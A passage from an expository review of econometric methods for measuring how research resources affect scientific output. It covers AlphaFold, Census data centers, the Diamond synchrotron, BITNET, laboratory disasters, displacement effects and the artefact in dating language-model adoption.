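This is also an exposure comparison, and it is more convincing than the comparison of paper counts. The groups differ in exactly what AlphaFold supplied, the gap between them began to close when the predictions appeared, and the scientists recorded which prediction they used.

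### Relative gains when total output is flat

In the 15 June 2026 version of *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans measure each protein's exposure as the share of it that AlphaFold predicted with reasonable confidence, which averages 87 percent. They then ask whether proteins with higher shares attracted more experimental structures after 2021.

They estimate that a fully covered protein received 41 percent more deposits than it would have with no coverage. For proteins that had a structure before 2017, the estimated gain in further structures is 64 percent. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing the top and bottom quarters by coverage is more realistic. That comparison gives gains of 14 and 21 percent, respectively.

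The 41 percent rise in deposits is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total barely changed, because Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones. Work could have moved from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones without changing the total. Mohnen and Gans state in their abstract that AlphaFold "increased experimental activity", but a comparison between proteins cannot establish that.

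The 41 percent figure also depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold predicted worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to advances in electron microscopy, which helped with large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes, and they adjust for such characteristics. Their explanation is reasonable, but whether the result is positive or negative depends on it. The gain in further structures for already solved proteins appears without adjustment.

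Measuring exposure by degree requires a stronger form of parallel trends. The usual form assumes that proteins with 60 and 90 percent coverage would have changed alike without AlphaFold. The stronger form also assumes that the proteins with 60 percent coverage would have gained as much as the others did if their coverage had been 90 percent. No data can test this added assumption, because nobody can observe the same protein at two levels of coverage.

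First structures of previously unsolved proteins did not increase. The estimate is a fall of 31 percent, but Mohnen and Gans also find signs of a decline when they treat 2016 as the release date, so part of the fall predates AlphaFold. First structures also shifted towards proteins with solved relatives. Structures with a new type of fold became 62 percent rarer as coverage went from none to full, while structures showing a known protein in a new shape became 41 percent more common.

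Hill and Stein use solved proteins as their control group, but Mohnen and Gans find that experimental work on solved proteins responded strongly to good predictions. If other basic research on those proteins benefited too, the control group was partly affected by the release, and Hill and Stein's estimate of 16 to 25 percent understates the effect on unsolved proteins.

### Early drug research

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and an early step in finding a drug is to test which small molecules bind. Hill and Stein count these tests in ChEMBL, a public database that draws mainly on published papers. After the release, tests on unsolved proteins rose by 2 percent relative to tests on solved ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

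The lack of a visible shift is weak evidence that no shift occurred. Based on the standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent, so the true effect could be as large as the average effect on basic research. Only about 1 percent of the proteins had any recorded test, and drug companies leave much of their work unpublished.

If the effect really is close to zero, one possible reason is that scientists had already solved the structures of the proteins most useful for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this, citing an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. They think it more likely that a structure alone is not enough, because companies also want evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, and that research has barely begun for many unsolved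 proteins. If they are right, drug research would follow later, but the data end in 2024, too early to show whether it does.

### People who chose to use AlphaFold

An alternative is to compare researchers who used AlphaFold with researchers who did not. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) did this in *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation. They identified users through direct and indirect citations to AlphaFold's main papers, and compared them with ordinary structural biologists and with users of other recent advances in the field. According to the lab's web page for the project, also titled *AI in Science*, Google DeepMind supported the work but the lab kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

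According to the summary report of 25 November 2025, researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than the baseline, but published only 2.5 percent more papers.

These researchers chose to use AlphaFold, and whatever led them to it may also have raised their output. Suppose a laboratory wins a large grant to determine the structures of twenty proteins. It hires staff, starts citing AlphaFold because predictions will help with the project, and submits more structures over the next three years. Its output would have risen without AlphaFold, perhaps by nearly as much. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson match researchers on their earlier careers, but this does not account for a new grant or a change of plan. They acknowledge that resources and priorities may have influenced who adopted the tool, and that they cannot establish strict causal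 links.

Comparing AlphaFold's users with users of other new methods removes some of this selection effect. Energetic scientists tend to pick up new tools, so both groups should contain plenty of them. Users of most of the other methods had publication gains similar to the 2.5 percent for AlphaFold users. This could be because the gains mainly reflect the sort of person who adopts new methods, or because every new method helps a little. The comparison does not correct for cases like the laboratory in the example, which chose AlphaFold over other tools because it was about to solve structures.

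Whether a protein had a known structure in July 2021 was settled before the release, so researchers' later ambitions could not change it. Exposure is still far from random, since earlier scientists chose which proteins to solve. But Hill and Stein can check whether research on proteins with and without known structures was already diverging before the release. Their comparison covers every protein in both groups, including those whose predictions nobody opened, and doesn't depend on users citing AlphaFold.

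The two approaches give different answers on whether AlphaFold leads scientists to study unfamiliar proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson associate its use with more novel protein structures and infer that it encourages exploration. Mohnen and Gans find that good predictions shifted first structures towards proteins with known relatives. Both patterns can be real, because adventurous scientists may be the most likely to cite AlphaFold even if the predictions shift the field as a whole towards more familiar proteins. The second result is more relevant to a funder who wants to know the effect of releasing a tool, though the decline in first structures it reports began too early for AlphaFold to explain all of it.

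### Satellite maps and cloud cover

Abhishek Nagaraj used a similar idea in *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2021) to study Landsat, the US satellite imaging programme. Landsat's images were available to prospectors everywhere, but cloud cover and gaps in imaging meant that some regions had usable images before others, so prospectors could learn much more about some regions than others. Nagaraj concluded that the images increased gold discoveries and encouraged new firms to enter. Hill and Stein cite the study as an earlier case of better data widening the search.

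Cloud cover is in one respect a better source of variation than the history of protein research. Scientists had solved the proteins that interested them, but cloud cover does not depend on what geologists think of a region. Comparisons based on cloud cover can still mislead if cloudy regions differ in other ways that start to matter at the same time, for example if a rise in the gold price makes remote rainforest worth exploring. Gaps in imaging need more scrutiny than clouds. Those caused by technical faults are close to accidental, but a satellite operator may choose to image regions that already look promising.

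The outcome also differs, since a gold discovery is a commercial result, unlike a paper. The design is still useful here because a resource open to everyone can have accidental gaps, which let researchers compare what it covers with what it misses.

### Shifts between groups

An exposure design estimates how much more the heavily exposed units gained than the lightly exposed ones, not the total gain from the release. The year effects in the regression absorb anything AlphaFold did for all proteins alike, so if it made every biologist's work a little faster, the estimate leaves that benefit out. If biologists switched from solved proteins to unsolved ones, the estimate counts the switch twice, as a gain for the unsolved proteins and a loss for the solved ones. The same applies to comparisons of regions with clear and cloudy satellite images. Comparing AlphaFold's users with other researchers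 would also miss any benefit that both groups shared.

A finding about shares of research can easily sound like a finding about the total amount, as in *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025). They asked whether AlphaFold would reinforce the existing hierarchy of universities or help lower-ranked ones compete, and measured each university's share of the protein papers in 17 leading journals. In protein research outside structural biology, the lowest-ranked group's share rose from 26 to 30 percent in the two years after AlphaFold2 appeared. They conclude that AI can lower barriers to entry.

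The timing fits less well in structural biology, where most of the same group's gain in share came within two years of the first AlphaFold in 2018, before the free database existed. The regressions in the February 2025 paper count every year from 2019 as treated, so they mix the effect of free predictions with whatever caused that earlier shift. Because shares must add up to 100 percent, the lowest-ranked universities could also have gained 4 points even if every group of universities published fewer papers.

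## Access that reaches some researchers before others

Anyone online could open AlphaFold's predictions the day DeepMind posted them, but a secure data room or a particle accelerator mainly helps the people who can get to it. When one city gets such a facility years before another, economists can compare people or institutions instead of proteins, genes or mice. They track what researchers publish before and after they get access, and use similar researchers who are still waiting, or who never get access, as the control group.

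Tracking researchers also reveals some switching between resources that a count of papers about one resource would miss. If an economist takes up a new dataset and drops an old one, papers on the new dataset rise but her total output does not. The drawback is that researchers, unlike genes, can move to where the access is, and a new facility often brings money and staff with it.

### A data room on campus

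The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual firms and workers. Outside researchers can analyse these records only in secure rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. They must have an approved project, pass a security check and swear an oath of confidentiality, and officials review every result before it leaves the room. Researchers once had to travel to the Bureau's headquarters near Washington, but between 1994 and 2019 the Bureau and its partner institutions opened 31 centers around the country.

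Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, measured what happened to economists when a center opened where they worked. The September 2024 revision, the source of the figures here, covers 10,060 US economists who do mainly empirical work, from 1990 to 2019. About 79 percent of them never had a center at their institution. Of the rest, 928 gained access when a center opened, 615 gained it by moving, and 532 had it throughout.

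The regression includes a separate level of output for each economist, much as Furman and Stern's included one for each paper. It also allows output to change differently over time in each of seven tiers of university, so a boom at the top departments does not count as an effect of the centers.

| Yearly outcome per economist | Average | Change with a local center |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using the confidential data | 0.005 | about +117% |
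| Papers citing earlier work based on the data | 0.041 | +26% to +42% |
| Papers in 19 leading journals | 0.126 | +18% |
| Papers weighted by citations | 4.9 | +25% to +35% |

Use of the data more than doubled, from a very low starting level. In a department with 40 empirical economists, these estimates imply about one extra paper using the data every four years, and nearly one extra paper a year in a leading journal. The event study shows no upward trend before the openings. Publications in leading journals stayed low for the first few years after the openings and then rose, which is consistent with normal publication delays.

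### How a place comes to be chosen

Universities competed for the centers, so the winners may have been departments that were already improving. Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed nine users and administrators about this. A former administrator recalled that the National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the centers, wanted researchers in different parts of the country to have similar access. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had a center. Some centers also opened years after the grant, for reasons that had little to do with research.

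According to the interviews, interest in a center often began with a change in university leadership or a campaign by one researcher. Nagaraj and Tranchero treat such causes as accidental, but a new dean who lobbies for a data center may also hire assistants for empirical economists or reduce their teaching loads, which could increase their research even without the center.

They check for this in several ways. Theorists at the same universities, under the same deans, did not publish more after a center opened. A dean might favour only empirical work, so they also compare empirical economists across fields. Those in labour, public, international and environmental economics, where the data are most useful, gained more than those in fields such as development, although this comparison is less precise. Economists at other universities in the same city also gained, and their deans had probably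 not led the bid for the center. Some other change is unlikely to have produced all of these patterns.

A political dispute over where to build Britain's Diamond Light Source allowed a different kind of comparison. Diamond is a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off intense X-rays that reveal the structure of molecules and materials. It had a planned cost of £380 million and opened near Oxford in January 2007. The government had first planned to build it at Daresbury, near Manchester, beside the country's existing synchrotron. The Wellcome Trust, a charity paying 14 percent of the cost, argued for the Oxford site, and the government chose it in March 2000 amid heated debate in Parliament and the press.

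Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My Precious! The Location and Diffusion of Scientific Research*, used Daresbury, the runner-up site, as the comparison. Research clusters tend to grow anyway, and a place that nearly won should show how much a strong cluster grows without the new machine. Helmers and Overman report in a summary on an LSE blog that being close to Diamond led scientists within 25 kilometres to produce about 11 percent more papers from 2000 to 2010. The details below come from the July 2013 draft, Helmers and Overman (2013), which gives the effect as about six standard deviations rather than as a percentage.

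A runner-up site is a good control only if the judges saw little difference between the sites' prospects. Wellcome preferred the Oxford site because it expected greater scientific benefits there, close to the university and other large facilities. If Wellcome was right, some of the extra growth might have come without Diamond. In the draft, papers in related fields were similarly scarce around both sites before 2007. That similarity is reassuring, but it does not show that Wellcome's forecast was wrong.

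Daresbury's old synchrotron closed in August 2008, so part of the gap between the two places could come from a decline in research near Daresbury. Helmers and Overman therefore add a third research cluster, around Newcastle, that neither gained nor lost a synchrotron. They find little sign that the closure reduced research near Daresbury. However, the comparison rests on one winning site and one losing site, and anything else that affected research near Oxford after 2007 would look like an effect of Diamond.

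### Researchers who move and staff who come with the machine

If productive scientists move to be near a facility, output rises there and falls in the places they left. Nagaraj and Tranchero get similar results when they leave out economists who gained access by moving. Departments with new centers did not grow, attract more stars or hire better people than before. The 2013 draft on Diamond traces scientists' moves through the addresses on their papers. Only 28 scientists moved between distant institutions after the opening, with five moving into the 25-kilometre circle and five moving out.

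Relocation therefore explains little in either case, but an area can also gain scientists who are new to research. The draft and the published article differ on whether such scientists explain the increase in papers near Diamond. In the draft, the number of nearby papers that did not use Diamond rose, but the number of people writing them did not rise significantly in statistical terms. Helmers and Overman concluded that Diamond had made its neighbours more productive. However, the estimated rise in authors was large, and the data were too noisy to rule it out. The published abstract attributes the effect to an increase in inputs rather than in scientists' productivity, and the LSE summary identifies these inputs as new scientists.

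The difference matters to a funder. Under the draft's interpretation, a synchrotron helps existing scientists nearby do more. Under the published version's interpretation, more people do research near Oxford, and some of them might otherwise have started their careers at another university.

Diamond also employs scientists and technicians who run experiments on samples that outside users send in. When these staff appear as authors, their papers count as output from the area. The 11 percent is therefore the combined effect of the machine and its staff. A funder who bought the same machine without hiring expert staff should expect a smaller effect.

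### More research, or more use of the resource

Most of the gain from access to Census data went to economists who never used the data. When Nagaraj and Tranchero drop everyone who ever did, the effects shrink by only 21 to 25 percent. The extra papers that used the data can account for at most about a quarter of the extra papers in leading journals (0.006 out of 0.023 a year).

They attribute this to awareness. Economists near a center cited more research based on the data, moved towards the topics it covers, and more often mentioned methods such as difference-in-differences. The gains appeared only among economists who cited such research, and not in departments where few colleagues used the data. The split by citations is weak evidence because the citing happens after the center opens. Economists who write more papers for any reason also cite more work of every kind, so they are more likely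 to be in the group that seems to benefit. The split by department is somewhat better evidence, although departments that take up new data quickly may be improving in other ways.

Leading journals publish a limited number of papers, so if economists with a center take more of the places, others get fewer. An 18 percent gain for one group therefore need not mean any gain for economics. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that $100,000 spent on a center shared by a mid-sized group of institutions yields 3.14 extra papers in leading journals, compared with 0.48 for the same sum in research grants. In both cases, some of the extra papers must have displaced other economists' work. Nagaraj and Tranchero also find that policy documents cited more of the treated economists' papers, and these citations have no such fixed limit.

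A study of an early computer network has the same limit by design. BITNET began linking universities in 1981 and let scholars send e-mail and exchange files. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 US universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. They compared pairs of universities, since a connection is of little use until the other side has one too. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs, they recorded whether the two universities wrote any paper together in each year. Once both had joined BITNET, collaboration rose by 40 to 50 percent compared with pairs in which at least one had not.

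The number of papers in the seven journals did not change systematically over the period. Agrawal and Goldfarb point out that their estimate therefore captures a shift from papers written within one university to papers written across several. It does not show that engineers produced more research.

The estimate also assumes that universities did not join BITNET just as their engineers were becoming more outward-looking. The network served every faculty, so electrical engineers' plans probably seldom determined when a university joined. But a university modernising its computers may have joined BITNET and bought its engineers better equipment in the same year.

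Patent data suggest that BITNET did more than rearrange authorship, since the number of patents is not fixed. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams. They found no effect on patenting by company inventors without university ties, or on patents with little connection to science. A general local boom in patenting would probably have increased both.

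A count of papers based on experiments at Diamond measures only use, because hardly any such papers could exist before it opened. Some users told Helmers and Overman that they would otherwise have gone to synchrotrons abroad, and others that they could not have done the work at all. Helmers and Overman therefore also count related papers that did not use the machine, which they identified by finding the papers whose reference lists overlapped most with those of Diamond papers. This method favours papers from the same years as the Diamond papers, and perhaps from the same teams, which would make related research appear to grow near Diamond after 2007. They concede that the low counts before the opening may partly reflect this method.

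### Which institutions take part

Agrawal and Goldfarb ranked the 270 universities by their federal research funding before 1981 and split them into three equal tiers. The middle tier gained most from BITNET, largely through work with the top tier, even though the top tier had the most research to collaborate on. They suggest that the top-tier university won the grants and ran the expensive equipment, then sent data over the network for the middle-tier university to analyse.

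Collaborations between top and middle universities grew most when the two were close together, even though e-mail saves more effort when colleagues are far apart. E-mail seems to have helped researchers who could also meet in person more than those at remote universities with no top university nearby.

The Census centers show which researchers lose out when access requires travel. Use of the data falls by more than half over the first 50 miles from a center. More than five miles from the host institution, the users are mainly researchers with outside funding, because they can pay an assistant to get clearance and work in the room. Economists from institutions outside the group that supports a center usually also pay a fee of $15,000 to $20,000 a year. A new center therefore matters most to researchers who could not have paid to overcome the distance. Diamond gives academics free time on the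 machine and pays British users' travel costs, but the measured gain was still concentrated around Oxford, already one of the country's strongest research areas.

Subsidised journals are a recent case in which access depends more on eligibility and cost than on distance. The Hinari programme gives institutions, mostly in poorer countries, free or cheap online access to health research. Carpentier, Cuntz and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Access to Knowledge and Women in Science*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, follow more than 600 institutions in 80 countries that joined at different times. They conclude that access raised both women's research output and their share of the scientists who publish. The effects were largest in countries where men and women were least equal in education.

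A triple difference compares groups inside each institution, as well as institutions that gained access with those that did not. In an invented example, women's papers rise from 10 to 15 a year and men's from 20 to 22 at universities that join a journal access program, while both groups gain 2 at universities that have not joined. Women gained 3 more papers than men where access improved and no more than men elsewhere, so the triple difference is 3. This method removes any growth that lifted men and women equally at the universities that joined, such as growth from a new research building. It also removes any effect of the journals that was the same for both groups, so the result does not show whether access caused any of the 2 extra papers by men. The result can also mislead if universities joined while they were recruiting more women.

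### What losing access reveals

Fires and floods avoid some of these problems because they are not aimed at places where research is about to take off, and they do not bring new staff. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected reports of 296 accidents, attacks and natural disasters at research institutions. They dropped cases with trivial damage, apparent carelessness or deaths among the scientists, and those where they could not identify the victims. This left 102 events and 244 heads of damaged laboratories. They matched each laboratory head to a scientist elsewhere with a similar field, career stage, publication record and institution.

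The two groups published at similar rates before the event. Afterwards, the heads of damaged laboratories published 16 percent fewer papers than their matches, or 18 percent fewer when papers are weighted by the standing of the journal. In the accepted version of the article, the average scientist shows no sign of recovery 20 years later. The table gives the weighted figures by type of damage, converted from the published coefficients to percentages.

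| Laboratory heads | Change in weighted papers |
|---|---|
| Same department, no damage | +8% (not significant) |
| Damage under $100,000 | −8% (not significant) |
| $100,000 to $1 million | −20% |
| $1 million to $10 million | −26% |
| $10 million or more | −21% (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Lost only equipment and space that money could replace | −6% (not significant) |
| Lost things they had made themselves | −24% |

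Colleagues in the same department published as much as before, so the fall does not reflect general trouble there. Distress is also an unlikely cause, because the number of papers with the laboratory head as first author did not fall. The number with the head as last author, which tend to depend most on the laboratory's equipment and materials, fell by 18 percent.

Recovery depended most on whether the lost objects could be replaced. A fire in Santa Cruz in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop, whereas an insurer can replace an incubator within months, sometimes with a better one. Scientists in the oldest third of laboratories who lost only standard equipment published about 63 percent more afterwards. Those who lost their own creations had to start again, and many turned to new topics. Older laboratories recovered better, perhaps because their owners had been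 holding on to nearly exhausted lines of research. Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that older laboratories also differ in funding and in the seniority of their heads, which could explain part of this.

These results are indirect evidence about shared resources, since most of the destroyed objects belonged to a single laboratory. They suggest that a repository protects against loss, a benefit that studies of new access can easily miss. If the Santa Cruz strains had also been in a public collection, the scientists could have ordered them again.

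Studying what happens when people lose a resource can show how far they depended on it. A rise in use after a resource opens cannot show this. If a tool disappears and its users' output soon recovers, they had good alternatives. But the harm from losing a resource may be a poor estimate of the benefit from gaining it. A fire destroys half-finished work and hits people who have spent years building their research around what they lose. A newcomer who gets the same material has made no such investment and may gain much less. Similarly, a team that has built its tools around one AI model could lose more when the developer withdraws it than a new team would gain from getting access.

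The measured effect also depends on whether a study follows scientists or departments. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, studied German science under the Nazis and during the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of scientists through dismissals reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted. Bombing that destroyed 10 percent of facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. Waldinger followed departments, which may explain why the damage from bombing was temporary while the damage from laboratory fires lasted. Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out that a department can rebuild and replace its members even if the scientists who lost their life's work never recover. A funder interested in a field's total output should give more weight to results for departments.

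The closest case to losing a shared resource is a 1989 fire at the Jackson Laboratory, the repository that later supplied DuPont's patented mice to academics. The fire killed about 400,000 mice and caused a shortage across North America. In *Fire and Mice*, Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler (2020) link the shortage to particular strains and the scientists who used them, so they can compare researchers who depended on the same supplier but on different mice. Scientists with no substitute strain felt the shortage most, and those affected did more work on topics that were new to them.

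## Displaced research, mistimed treatment and too few events

Researchers may change topics when a resource opens, as they do when they lose one, and the papers they write with it may replace papers they would have written about something else. Careful matching and accidental timing don't protect a study from this displacement, because it affects the control group only after access changes.

### Ten opened datasets and 190 others

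In an invented example, a field uses 200 datasets, and each leads to 10 papers a year. A funder opens ten of them, and each of the ten gains 4 papers. All 40 extra papers come from researchers who would otherwise have used one of the other 190 datasets, so those lose about 0.21 papers each (40 divided by 190).

| Papers a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per opened dataset | 10 | 14 | +4 |
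| Per other dataset | 10 | 9.79 | −0.21 |
| Whole field | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The difference-in-differences is 4 − (−0.21), or about 4.2 papers per opened dataset. Multiplying by ten suggests that the funder caused 42 extra papers a year, but the field gained none.

If all 40 papers had been new, the other datasets would have stayed at 10 and the estimate would have been 4. The field would have gained 40 more papers than in the first case, but the estimate would have differed by only 0.21, which noise would hide. For instance, if the yearly change in a dataset's papers has a standard deviation of 5, the average change across 190 datasets has a standard error of 0.36.

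A small control group can make the error much larger. Economists prefer controls that resemble the treated units, but users often leave those same controls for the treated units. If all 40 papers had come from the ten closest substitutes, and those ten had also served as the controls, each control would have lost 4 papers and the estimate would have been 8.

All of these estimates are relative effects, which measure how much more the opened datasets gained than the controls. The 20 to 30 percent reduction that Williams found for Celera's genes is also a relative effect. A funder who wants to know whether a field produced more research needs the total effect.

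### Finding where the papers came from

Losses are easier to find when they are concentrated. Suppose the 40 papers came from just 20 close substitutes, which lost 2 each, while the other 170 datasets did not change. An economist who can identify the substitutes can use the 170 as controls for both other groups. The 10 opened datasets gained 4 papers each and the 20 substitutes lost 2 each, so the estimated net change is 10 × 4 − 20 × 2 = 0, which is correct.

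*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) applies similar reasoning to policies that affect neighbouring areas. The method works only if the policy doesn't change outcomes far away. For research, distance means how different two subjects are. *The Elasticity of Science*, a study of funding from the National Institutes of Health, gives some reason to expect losses to be local. It found that getting scientists to change topics even slightly takes a substantial amount of money. A free dataset may therefore draw few people from distant subjects.

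Checking close substitutes, as Furman and Stern did with related papers by the same scientists, can still miss a loss that is spread thinly over hundreds of resources or hidden by general growth in the field.

Another check is to add up everything each researcher publishes, since that total does not rise if someone merely switches to the new resource. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) tracked how much researchers published in total, and what kind of work it was, after hackers adapted Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing system, for other uses.

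A researcher's total output does not show what her colleagues lose if her new paper takes their place in a journal or helps her win a grant they needed. A comparison limited to established researchers also leaves out anyone who started doing research because of the resource.

Economists can also count people who come from other fields. Newcomers are good evidence that a resource did more than rearrange work among its existing users, but a chemist who takes up protein research may leave a chemistry project unfinished. Whether that matters depends on the funder. A charity that wants more AI safety research may be glad to draw people away from other machine learning work, while a government that pays for both would want to know how much of the other work was lost.

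Even if the total number of papers stays the same, displacement can change what researchers discover. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studied the search for genes to target in treating diseases. Diseases for which early data pointed to a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than those where early efforts failed. The early success apparently drew researchers to the gene they already had data on and away from others that might have been better. To separate this effect from differences between diseases, the study used genetic overlaps between humans and laboratory mice, which make some genes cheaper to study for reasons unrelated to their promise as targets.

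### Measuring a whole field

The most direct way to look for displacement is to add up a field's output, including the work of people who never used the new resource. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) did this for the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States. Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but 0.06 for every American one in statistics. More than 1,000 of them emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, many to the United States, so some American specialists faced far more new competition than others.

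Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. They were less likely to write exceptional papers, and more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. This is again a relative effect, so to estimate the total, Borjas and Doran used how mathematicians' output changed with age before 1992 to predict what the affected Americans would have published. The Americans fell short of that prediction by roughly as much as the émigrés published in the United States. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

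The prediction assumes that the earlier age pattern would have continued. If jobs in these specialties had become scarcer after 1992 for another reason, the resulting loss would look like displacement. Displacement may be smaller when a dataset opens, because any number of people can use it, while mathematicians compete for a limited number of posts. Researchers' time is still limited, however.

Output in a control group can fall for reasons other than displacement. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) compared more than 28,000 biomedical subject headings in 2019 and 2020. Output on subjects related to Covid-19 rose 6.5-fold on average, while publications on unrelated subjects fell by 10 to 12 percent. Riccaboni and Verginer conclude that pandemic research displaced other work. But *Collateral damage*, which also covers fields outside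 medicine, found similar declines in medical and non-medical publications. Few non-medical researchers could have switched to studying the virus, so closed laboratories and other disruption probably explain part of the fall.

### Dating adoption from the first detected paper

A study can also go wrong by recording access at the wrong time, especially if it infers the date from the research it is trying to explain. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, asked whether researchers post more papers after they start using language models. Nobody records when a researcher starts, so they used a program that estimates from an abstract's wording whether a language model helped to write it, and dated each author's adoption from the first abstract it flagged. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, adopters then posted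 36, 53 and 60 percent more papers on three large preprint servers.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that this way of dating adoption creates an apparent rise even if language models have no effect. The figures here come from the preprint of 19 May 2026. The comment has since appeared in *PNAS*, according to RITM, a research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

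Suppose a researcher finishes two papers in half of all months and none in the other half, so her average stays at one paper a month. A useless detector flags each paper by coin toss. Over 16 typical months, she has eight months with two papers and eight with none. The detector flags at least one paper in six of the eight productive months and neither paper in the other two. The ten months without a flag therefore contain only four papers.

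| Month | Her average output |
|---|---|
| Before the first flag | 0.4 papers |
| Month of the first flag | 2 papers |
| After the first flag | 1 paper |

Her output seems to rise by 150 percent, from 0.4 papers a month to 1. The months before the first flag are by definition months without a flag, and she often finished nothing in such months. The later months are not selected this way, so they show her true average.

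An event study may not expose the problem. Every month between the release of ChatGPT and an author's first flag is a month without a flag, so output can look flat and then rise, as it would if the technology raised output. Subtracting the output of authors with no flagged papers does not help, because all their months after the release are also months without a flag and their output stays low throughout.

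Renault and colleagues derive a formula for authors whose papers arrive randomly at a steady rate. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the apparent later output is 1/(1 − *p*) times the earlier output, so a 20 percent chance produces a 25 percent rise. Even with a perfect detector, if an author used a language model for a random fifth of her papers and gained nothing from it, the months before her first use would still tend to be less productive.

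They also simulated 100,000 authors whose underlying productivity never changed, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. A test designed to give false positives 5 percent of the time found a positive effect in 99.8 percent of cases when they dated adoption from the first flag, and in 4.9 percent when they chose the dates at random.

Finally, they rebuilt the original analysis for the largest of the three servers and replaced the detector's signal with meaningless signals. The table converts their average coefficients to percentages.

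| What counted as adoption | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the detector | 43% |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| First paper flagged at random | 35% |
| First abstract flagged by the detector, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Renault and colleagues argue that a rise of this kind is not evidence that language models affect productivity, because the method produces a rise whether or not there is an effect. They do not conclude that language models leave productivity unchanged.

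### What the reply establishes

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in August 2026 to the comment on their original study, in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Its size depends on how often the detector flags a paper. Their detector flagged 14.7 percent of papers, while the random flags in the comment covered 10, 20 or 30 percent, so they repeated the random flagging at 14.7 percent. Relative to the month before the first flag, later output was still about 13 percent higher with the real detector than with the random flags.

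They also tried comparisons in which the artefact should cancel out. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and measured their output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Output rose by 17 or 25 percent, depending on how strict the detector was. When they applied the same procedure to years before ChatGPT, the change was about zero. This comparison has no control group, so the measured increase includes the effect of anything else that raised adopters' output between 2022 and 2024.

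In another analysis, Kusumegi and colleagues kept the original dating but added future adopters to the control group. Future adopters also go from months without a flag to ordinary months, so the false rise appears in both groups and subtraction removes it. The remaining difference was 7 percent. They regard this as a lower bound, because the future adopters' output would include any real benefit once they adopted.

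The reply makes a good case that the association is not purely an artefact, but its percentage estimates range from 7 to 25 percent, below the original 36 percent for that server. It does not claim that language models caused the increase. A researcher with several nearly finished papers has more reason than most to try a writing tool, and would have posted more papers anyway.

Dating the adoption of an open-weight model from a laboratory's first paper to name it produces the same artefact. Using the date of a release or licence change avoids this, because that date does not depend on what the laboratory published.

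### Using treated units as controls

Estimates can be wrong even when the dates are accurate if units gain access at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. An ordinary regression compares units whose access has just changed with units whose access did not change that year. The second group can include units that are still responding to access they gained earlier.

Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, illustrate this with an example about two states, and the same numbers can be applied to two collections of cell lines. Opening a collection produces 1 extra paper in the first year and 4 in the second. Neither collection would have any papers if it were not opened.

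| Papers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A, opened in year 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Collection B, opened in year 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between years 1 and 2, A gains 1 paper and B gains none, so the difference-in-differences is 1, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, B opens and gains 1 paper, while A, now serving as the control, gains 3, so the difference is −2. The regression averages the two and gives −0.5, even though opening a collection never reduced the number of papers.

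*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls the comparison of a late adopter with an early one a forbidden comparison. Newer estimators leave such comparisons out. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) describes a widely used method by Callaway and Sant'Anna, which splits the data into simple comparisons, each between units that gained access at a particular date and units that had not yet gained it or never would.

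Another method, by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, uses only observations without access to estimate each unit's level and each year's shift. It then predicts what each treated unit's outcome would have been without access and subtracts that from the actual outcome. In the example, it gives the correct effect of 1 for A in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3 because both collections are open by then, so there are no observations without access from which to estimate that year's shift.

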